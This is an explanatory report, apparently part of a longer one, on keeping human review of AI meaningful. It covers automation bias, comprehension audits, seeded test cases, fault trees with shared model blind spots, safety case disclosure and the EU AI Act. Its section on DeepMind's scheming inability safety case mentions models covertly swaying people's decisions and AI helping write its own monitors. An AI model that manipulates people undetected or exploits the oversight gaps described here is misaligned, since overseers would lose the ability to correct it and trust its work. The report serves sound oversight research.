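A growing workload gives reviewers more reason to use AI secretly and less time to practise without it. Baumann and colleagues note that submissions to academic conferences are already growing faster than the supply of reviewers, and ICML says that generative AI has worsened the problem of authors submitting many small variations on one paper.

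Software has a similar problem. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, analysed code changes in open-source projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code from a typical regular contributor rose by 183%. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their earlier level on changes with no detected AI use, and to 36% on changes with detected AI use.

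Multiplying these figures suggests that the number of comments per contributor hardly grew, while the code nearly tripled. The calculation is rough because the figures come from slightly different groups. Fewer comments per line could also mean that the code had fewer faults or that automated checks had already found them. But the share of changes that received a human review stayed at about 80% where the researchers detected no AI use, so a company that counted only completed reviews would have noticed no difference.

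Leading AI companies rely on this kind of approval for their own research. Bodkin and colleagues report that AI writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". People who approve changes they haven't read may just have approval fatigue, but they may also no longer be able to judge the code. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library became worse at understanding, reading and debugging code.

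### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which resemble oral examinations, to find out whether people understand the work they approve. Independent auditors working inside an AI company choose a piece of research or code, such as a change to how a model is trained. They study it without telling the people responsible, then call those people to a meeting at short notice.

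At the meeting, the staff explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material but not to produce answers. No one has to know everything, but at least one person must be able to answer questions about each important aspect. The auditors look for signs that the team had this understanding when it approved the work. They don't expect anyone to explain the inner workings of a neural network beyond what the field understands.

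If the team fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team fixes the gap. After repeated failures, a whole unit can lose its authority to release anything. Individuals face no punishment, which should reduce the temptation to cheat.

The auditors can't examine everything, so they take a sample. If a share f of the company's projects would fail, and the auditors choose n of them at random, then:

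chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, while with a rate of 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. A small number of random audits can therefore reveal a widespread loss of understanding, but would probably miss a single dangerous change that nobody had understood. To find rarer failures, auditors would also have to look for warning signs, such as a large change that people had hardly discussed.

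An audit of this kind could expose hidden AI use and lost skill, because someone who had approved the work on a chatbot's advice would struggle to explain it unaided. But a team can understand a design well and still overlook a flaw in it, so passing the audit would not show how often the team misses harmful changes. The auditors may also use AI to prepare, though they must be able to justify their conclusions themselves. If they rely on the model that wrote the code, they could pick up the same misunderstanding as the team.

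Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that auditors who depend on a company for money or access may hesitate to fail it, and that competition could push companies to weaken the audits. Nobody has yet tried such an audit at a leading AI company, so it is not known how many teams would pass.

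## Keeping human judgment separate and testing whether it is

A company can keep a reviewer's judgment separate by controlling when she sees AI output, or by showing her none. Four arrangements do this, and each blocks a different way AI can influence her.

| Arrangement | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer records a judgment before the AI's answer appears | A verdict shaping her first reading | AI may have chosen the case, and she may change her mind when she sees the verdict |
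| The reviewer and the AI analyse the case separately, and someone combines the results | AI verdicts and summaries influencing her analysis | AI may have chosen the case, and whoever combines the results may defer to it |
| The AI looks for gaps after the reviewer has finished | AI framing or shortening her search | She may reject a correct addition, or feel reassured if the AI adds nothing |
| Reviewers judge a random sample of cases without AI | AI choosing, summarising or judging those cases | Everything outside the sample |

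All four work only if the reviewer reads the original case instead of an AI summary. None makes a case easier when it is hard for both people and AI, or stops the reviewer from secretly consulting a chatbot.

The same review tool can be much safer if the reviewer judges cases without seeing its verdict. Suppose the tool also misses 60% of the cases the filter missed. On the earlier figures, a reviewer who sees the tool's verdict first misses 44% of those cases, while a reviewer working alone misses 20%. If she works separately, and a suspicion from either her or the tool is enough to stop a case, then only the cases both miss get through. If her errors are independent of the tool's, that is 60% × 20% = 12% of the filter's misses. Even a tool that always repeated the filter's verdict would do no harm, because she would still miss only 20%.

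Separate judgments produce more false alarms when either one is enough to flag a conversation. If the reviewer and the tool each wrongly suspect 1% of a million harmless conversations, together they will raise about 20,000 false alarms, compared with 10,000 for the reviewer alone. Someone has to settle the cases where they disagree, and if that person routinely sides with the tool, the human judgment will again depend on it.

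### Four ways to divide a safety analysis

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) models how AI affects engineers who search a design for hazards. In serial dependency, the AI drafts a list of hazards and an engineer reviews it. The paper's example assumes the AI finds 65% of the hazards and an engineer working alone finds 85%.

The engineer's job is now to find the 35% that the AI missed. Siddique assumes that four effects reduce her ability to do so:

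- The AI's list narrows her idea of what counts as a hazard, leaving 80% of the possibilities in view.
- She spends 70% of her effort checking the list, leaving 30% for finding anything else.
- She keeps only 70% of the hazards she finds that the AI did not.
- Her managers see how fast the AI works and give her 60% of the usual time.

Multiplying these gives 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.101. She finds about 0.101 × 85% = 8.6% of the hazards the AI missed, which adds 3 percentage points to the AI's 65%. The final list contains 68% of the hazards, which is 17 points, or 20%, below the 85% she would have found alone. Her conditional miss rate rises from 15% to 91%.

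Siddique assumed these parameters, describes them as illustrative, and calls for experiments to estimate them. The multiplication also assumes that an engineer who puts in 30% of the effort finds 30% as many hazards, although people often find the most obvious hazards early.

A weaker version of the conclusion needs fewer assumptions. If the AI finds 65% of the hazards, the final list is worse than the engineer's own unless she keeps at least two-thirds of her usual ability to find what the AI missed. With Siddique's parameters, the AI would have to find about 84% of the hazards for the final list to match the engineer's own. The paper gives this threshold as 74%, which does not follow from its formula.

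| Structure | What the AI does | Hazards found, according to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Serial dependency | Drafts the analysis for a person to review | 68% |
| Independent analysis | Works separately from the people, and a lead analyst combines the results | 88% |
| Tool augmentation | Handles formatting, cross-references and paperwork | 84% |
| Human-initiated exploration | Looks for gaps in a finished human analysis | 90% |

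These results exaggerate the differences. The 88% comes from three human analysts and the 68% from one reviewer. With three reviewers, serial dependency would reach 73%. The 90% depends on the engineer having all the time she needs for her own analysis. If time pressure cut her detection rate by 15%, the amount Siddique considers typical for independent analysis, the result would fall to 81%, below the 85% she would find with enough time and no AI. A company that adopts a human-first arrangement therefore also has to give the reviewer enough time for independent analysis.

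Tool augmentation would suit parts of misuse review, since a tool could retrieve an account's history or fill in a report without affecting the verdict. Summarising a conversation is less clerical than it looks because it involves deciding which messages matter, as the pensioner case showed.

### Committing to an answer first

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites work by Buçinca and colleagues showing that people rely less on AI when they have to form a judgment before seeing its answer. It treats this as only indirect evidence about cases that both the person and the AI miss. It proposes an experiment that would vary whether people see the AI's verdict before or after making their own judgment, and measure whether they miss more of the AI's errors when they see its verdict first.

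In the radiography experiment by Rainey and colleagues, people who had already committed to an answer still became more accurate when the AI was right, and may have become slightly less accurate when it was wrong. But no group saw the AI's answer from the start, so the experiment cannot show how much committing to an answer first helped.

Asking people to look at a case before consulting the tool may not be enough. Alberdi and colleagues gave mammogram readers this instruction, yet the tool's marks may still have misled them. Unless readers record their first judgment, nobody can tell whether they followed the instruction or which decisions the marks changed.

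If the reviewer's first answer is final, she loses the AI's help, and in the running example she misses 20% of harmful cases instead of 11.5%. As before, this loss matters only if the filter lets through some of the cases it flags.

A compromise is to let the AI's answer raise suspicion about a case but not lower it. The reviewer records her judgment before seeing the AI's answer. She may then change "harmless" to "harmful" freely, but needs a colleague's agreement to change "harmful" to "harmless". If she responds to correct warnings as well as before, and the colleague allows no mistaken reversals, she misses 45 of the 900 cases the AI got right and 20 of the 100 it got wrong. Her overall miss rate is then 6.5%, lower than either 11.5% or 20%, although she will also stop more harmless cases. The ScreenTrustCAD breast-screening trial used a similar principle.

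Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer also takes time. In the study of court papers by Worledge and colleagues, an AI assistant cut review time by 25.9%, so a team without it would review about 26% fewer cases in the same time. If the same were true of misuse review, and reviewers could not read everything, the unaided team would catch more of the filter's misses if the aided reviewers missed more than about 41% of those they read. Reviewers who judged first and then considered the AI's answer would need more time than the unaided team.

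This delay may be unacceptable for urgent decisions. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, suggests asking people to decide before they see the system's output in tasks that are not time-sensitive. It also recommends that auditors check when and how that output appears.

### Measuring the conditional miss rate

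To find out whether an arrangement works, a company can use seeded cases, which are test cases with known answers that it mixes into reviewers' normal work. To measure the conditional miss rate, the seeded cases must be ones the filter gets wrong:

1. Collect harmful cases from past incidents, complaints and red-teaming, run the filter on them, and keep those it passes.
2. Randomly assign each case to be reviewed with the tool by some reviewers and without it by others.
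3. Have the tool produce its real output for each case, including any summary.
4. Count the misses in each group.

As in the mammography experiments, the miss rate without the tool shows how hard the cases are for people, and the difference in miss rates between the groups shows the tool's influence.

Suppose reviewers with the tool miss 30 of 100 seeded cases. The estimated conditional miss rate is 30%, with a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 9 points, which gives a range of roughly 21% to 39%. If the filter misses 10% of harmful cases, the joint miss rate is between about 2.1% and 3.9%. The company would need 400 cases to halve the margin.

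Detecting the tool's influence takes more data, because both groups' results are uncertain. If reviewers miss 30 of 100 cases with the tool and 20 of 100 without it, the difference is 10 points plus or minus 12, so the tool might have no effect. With 400 cases in each group, the margin would be 6 points. The 50-point difference in the running example would be obvious with 100 cases in each group.

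These margins hold only for 100 separate cases. If ten reviewers each judge the same ten cases, a single hard case can produce ten misses. With a correlation of 0.2 between judgments of the same case, the 100 judgments give about as much information as 36 independent ones, and the margin grows from 9 points to 15. Using the same few reviewers for every case causes a similar problem.

The test must also cover the queue. Suppose the company feeds 100 seeded cases into the system, 60 reach a reviewer, and reviewers miss 18 of those. Reviewers missed 30% of the cases they saw, but the conditional miss rate is 58% because the 40 cases that never reached a reviewer also count as misses. If the company had placed the cases directly on reviewers' screens, the test would not have detected those 40 misses, which are most of the total.

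Even a careful test can give results that are too optimistic. The company can collect only misses that somebody eventually discovered, and those may be easier to catch than the rest. Reviewers may also become more alert if the test makes harmful cases unusually common. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends repeating such measurements whenever either model changes, reporting each type of fault separately, keeping the test cases secret, and replacing them regularly. A company would also need to make sure a seeded case could not trigger a real penalty or a report to the police.

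Airport security already uses this method. The EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, in which software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable times, and screeners learn immediately whether they found them. This keeps screeners attentive and records their performance. A misuse team could do the same, although reviewers might learn to recognise the test cases from the immediate feedback.

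Random cases reviewed without AI provide a different check, because they include harms that nobody thought to put in the test. Suppose reviewers flag violations in 25 of 5,000 randomly chosen cases with the tool, and in 45 of another 5,000 without it. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a difference that large. Senior staff would then have to examine the flagged cases, since the unaided reviewers might have raised more false alarms. Working without the tool also gives reviewers regular practice, which may help them keep their skills.

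### Why override rates mislead

An override rate is much easier to collect than a conditional miss rate, but it can't replace one. Suppose a tool is wrong on 50 of 1,000 cases, and two reviewers each override it 50 times, a rate of 5%. The first overrides it on exactly the 50 cases it got wrong and makes no mistakes. The second overrides it on 50 cases it got right and accepts all 50 of its errors, so she makes 100 mistakes.

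The EDPS reports that Spanish police agreed with VioGén, a system that assesses domestic violence risk, in 95% of cases. This could mean that officers relied on it too much or that it was usually right. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* suggests also measuring how many deliberately planted errors reviewers catch.

Low override rates can also reflect pressure from managers. The EDPS describes a Polish system that sorted unemployed people into categories to decide how much help they would get. Advisers were officially allowed to override it, but some local managers discouraged or forbade this. The advisers' agreement with the system is therefore weak evidence that they thought it was right.

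*Builder, Defender, Breaker* sets out what a reviewer needs in order to make an independent contribution, with a sign that each condition holds.

| Condition | What it requires | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The reviewer can do the task unaided and practises regularly | Share of seeded faults caught without AI |
| Time | The reviewer has as long as a competent person needs | Typical review time compared with the time available, and length of the queue |
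| Information | The reviewer can see the evidence, its source and the machine's uncertainty | Missing fields in decision records |
| Judgment before verdict | The reviewer records a judgment before seeing the machine's answer | Share of decisions with such a record, and rate of disagreement |
| Vigilance | The reviewer regularly meets seeded faults and varying reliability | Seeded faults caught over time, and override rate compared with the machine's error rate |
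| Organisational independence | The reviewer does not work for the team that builds or runs the models | Reporting lines and declared conflicts of interest |
| Authority to halt | The reviewer can stop the system in time | Speed of stopping it in drills |

Most of these indicators show whether the conditions for good review exist, not whether the reviewer catches the filter's misses. Reviewers could record a prior judgment in every case and still abandon correct suspicions after seeing the verdict. Companies should therefore also count how often reviewers change a right answer to a wrong one. The seeded tests come closest to measuring the conditional miss rate, but only if they use faults the filter misses. The table is a proposal based on earlier research, and the paper did not test whether organisations that meet the table's conditions have fewer joint misses.

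### Redrawing the fault tree

The running example's original fault tree had two events under an AND gate, "the filter misses" and "the reviewer misses". Suppose the filter and the review tool both run on model A. The redrawn tree makes the model's blind spot a separate event and places it in both branches:

- A harmful case gets through if both of these happen (AND):
  - The filter passes the case, for either reason (OR):
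    - model A has a blind spot for it
    - the filter has some other fault
  - No reviewer stops the case, for any of these reasons (OR):
    - the case never reaches a reviewer
    - model A's blind spot makes the tool wrong, and the reviewer follows it
    - the tool is right, but the reviewer still misses the case

The blind spot is a single event that appears twice, so an analyst who calculated each branch separately and then multiplied the results would wrongly treat it as two independent events.

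Suppose the filter misses 10% of harmful cases, 6% because of the blind spot and 4% for other reasons. Half of these cases reach a reviewer. She misses 70% of harmful cases when the tool is wrong and 5% when it is right.

| How the case gets through | Calculation | Share of all harmful cases |
|---|---|---|
| It never reaches a reviewer | 10% × 50% | 5% |
| The blind spot affects both the filter and the tool, and the reviewer follows the tool | 6% × 50% × 70% | 2.1% |
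| Only the filter is wrong, but the reviewer misses the case anyway | 4% × 50% × 5% | 0.1% |
| Total | | 7.2% |

Multiplying the filter's 10% by the reviewer's overall miss rate of 11.5% would have given 1.15%, less than a sixth of the true figure. The redrawn tree also shows that sending every case to a reviewer is the better first fix. It would lower the total to 4.4% even if the reviewer still had the tool, while taking away the tool alone would lower it only to 6%. Doing both would lower it to 2%.

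Events that defeat both layers at once belong directly under the top event, joined by an OR gate. One example is the setting that turned off both blocking and logging for Anthropic's contractor conversations.

### What a safety case should disclose

A safety case that counts a reviewer as a safeguard layer should give outsiders enough information to draw this tree. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that developers describe how oversight and escalation work, provide logs and examples of failures, and show that the controls were operating in the setting the case covers. For a filter and a reviewer, that would mean disclosing:

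- the share of the filter's misses that reach a reviewer, and how the company chooses which cases she sees
- everything she sees before deciding, including AI summaries
- the model behind the filter and behind each review tool
- the conditional miss rate with and without the tool, with the number of test cases and the margin of error
- any checks for undisclosed AI use
- the changes that would make these results out of date

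Siddique notes that two hazard tables can look identical even if engineers did the thinking for one and accepted an AI's list for the other. An assessor therefore can't tell from the finished work and has to ask who did the analysis first. The EDPS similarly endorses telling the public whether human oversight itself relies on AI and, if so, which data and methods it uses.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) offer a template for documenting oversight, covering the technology that supports the overseers as well as the people and their organisation. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a human signature on every case is not evidence that it works.

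The external review shows what happens when a safety case leaves these details out. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm through scheming, because it lacked the necessary stealth or awareness of its situation. Part of its argument was that ordinary oversight had stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need comparable skill.

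Six reviewers spent about one day a week on the case for three months. They objected that DeepMind had not specified who would review the AI's work, who could approve it, how quickly anyone could intervene, or how to shut the system down. They also argued that AI is harder to oversee than employees because many copies of a model can make the same mistake and together produce more work than people can read. If AI helps write the monitors and logs that people later use to oversee it, the oversight is no longer independent of the AI.

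Some of the reviewers' strongest evidence came from DeepMind's own tests, in which models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without being detected. Their historical examples are less convincing. They cite a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024. The crash shows that a single approved change can do enormous damage without stealth, but because it was an accident, it doesn't show how often overseers would catch deliberate sabotage.

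The reviewers claimed only that the safety case had not justified its conclusion, not that Gemini would cause severe harm. DeepMind had already acknowledged several of the weaknesses. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the document to decide on deployment or had written it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for deployment.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Developers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" that they may tend to rely too much on the system's output, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) explains. Article 26(2) requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

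The EU AI Act's human oversight duties do not apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that a 2026 amendment postponed these duties but left them unchanged. They will apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than first planned, to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. Other high-risk systems, such as AI in regulated products, have until August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also says that the Act will take full effect in 2028. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) criticises the amendment, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment delayed those demands without fixing them.

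The main weakness for reviewers is that being aware of automation bias does not prevent it. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that developers could treat the duty as a requirement to display a notice. A notice would probably do little, since neither the warning to Skitka's participants nor the physicians' course in AI literacy prevented the bias.

The duty to make reviewers aware of automation bias also falls on the developer, who controls only some of its causes. A developer can change the interface and the instructions, but the organisation using the system decides how many cases a reviewer handles and how much time she gets. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26 should oblige these organisations to address automation bias too, although its text does not mention the bias.

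Enforcement would also be difficult. A single wrong decision can't prove that a reviewer relied too much on AI, and people may disagree about what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert testimony. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias might be the best standard, but doubt that lawmakers would impose the cost on every high-risk system. Seeded cases would supply the evidence courts lack, though a company might avoid running them if it feared a regulator would use the results against it.

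The Act also has an exemption that could cover some arrangements in which the human judges first. An Annex III system may fall outside the high-risk rules if its developer does not intend it to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Developers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify. A tool that looked for gaps after the reviewer had finished might qualify, even if reviewers often dropped correct suspicions when it disagreed with them.

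How much the human decision depends on the machine matters more under data protection law. In a case about the credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's highest court ruled that a score counts as an automated decision if it is decisive for the lender's final choice, even though a person formally makes that choice. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could meet the AI Act's oversight requirements and still make automated decisions under data protection law.

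The EDPS analysis offers no legal interpretation, but it similarly advises that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, organisations should presume that the system is making the decisions and add effective oversight. A cautious analyst could apply the same presumption to a filter backed by a reviewer who uses AI, setting the conditional miss rate at 100% until a test supports a lower figure.
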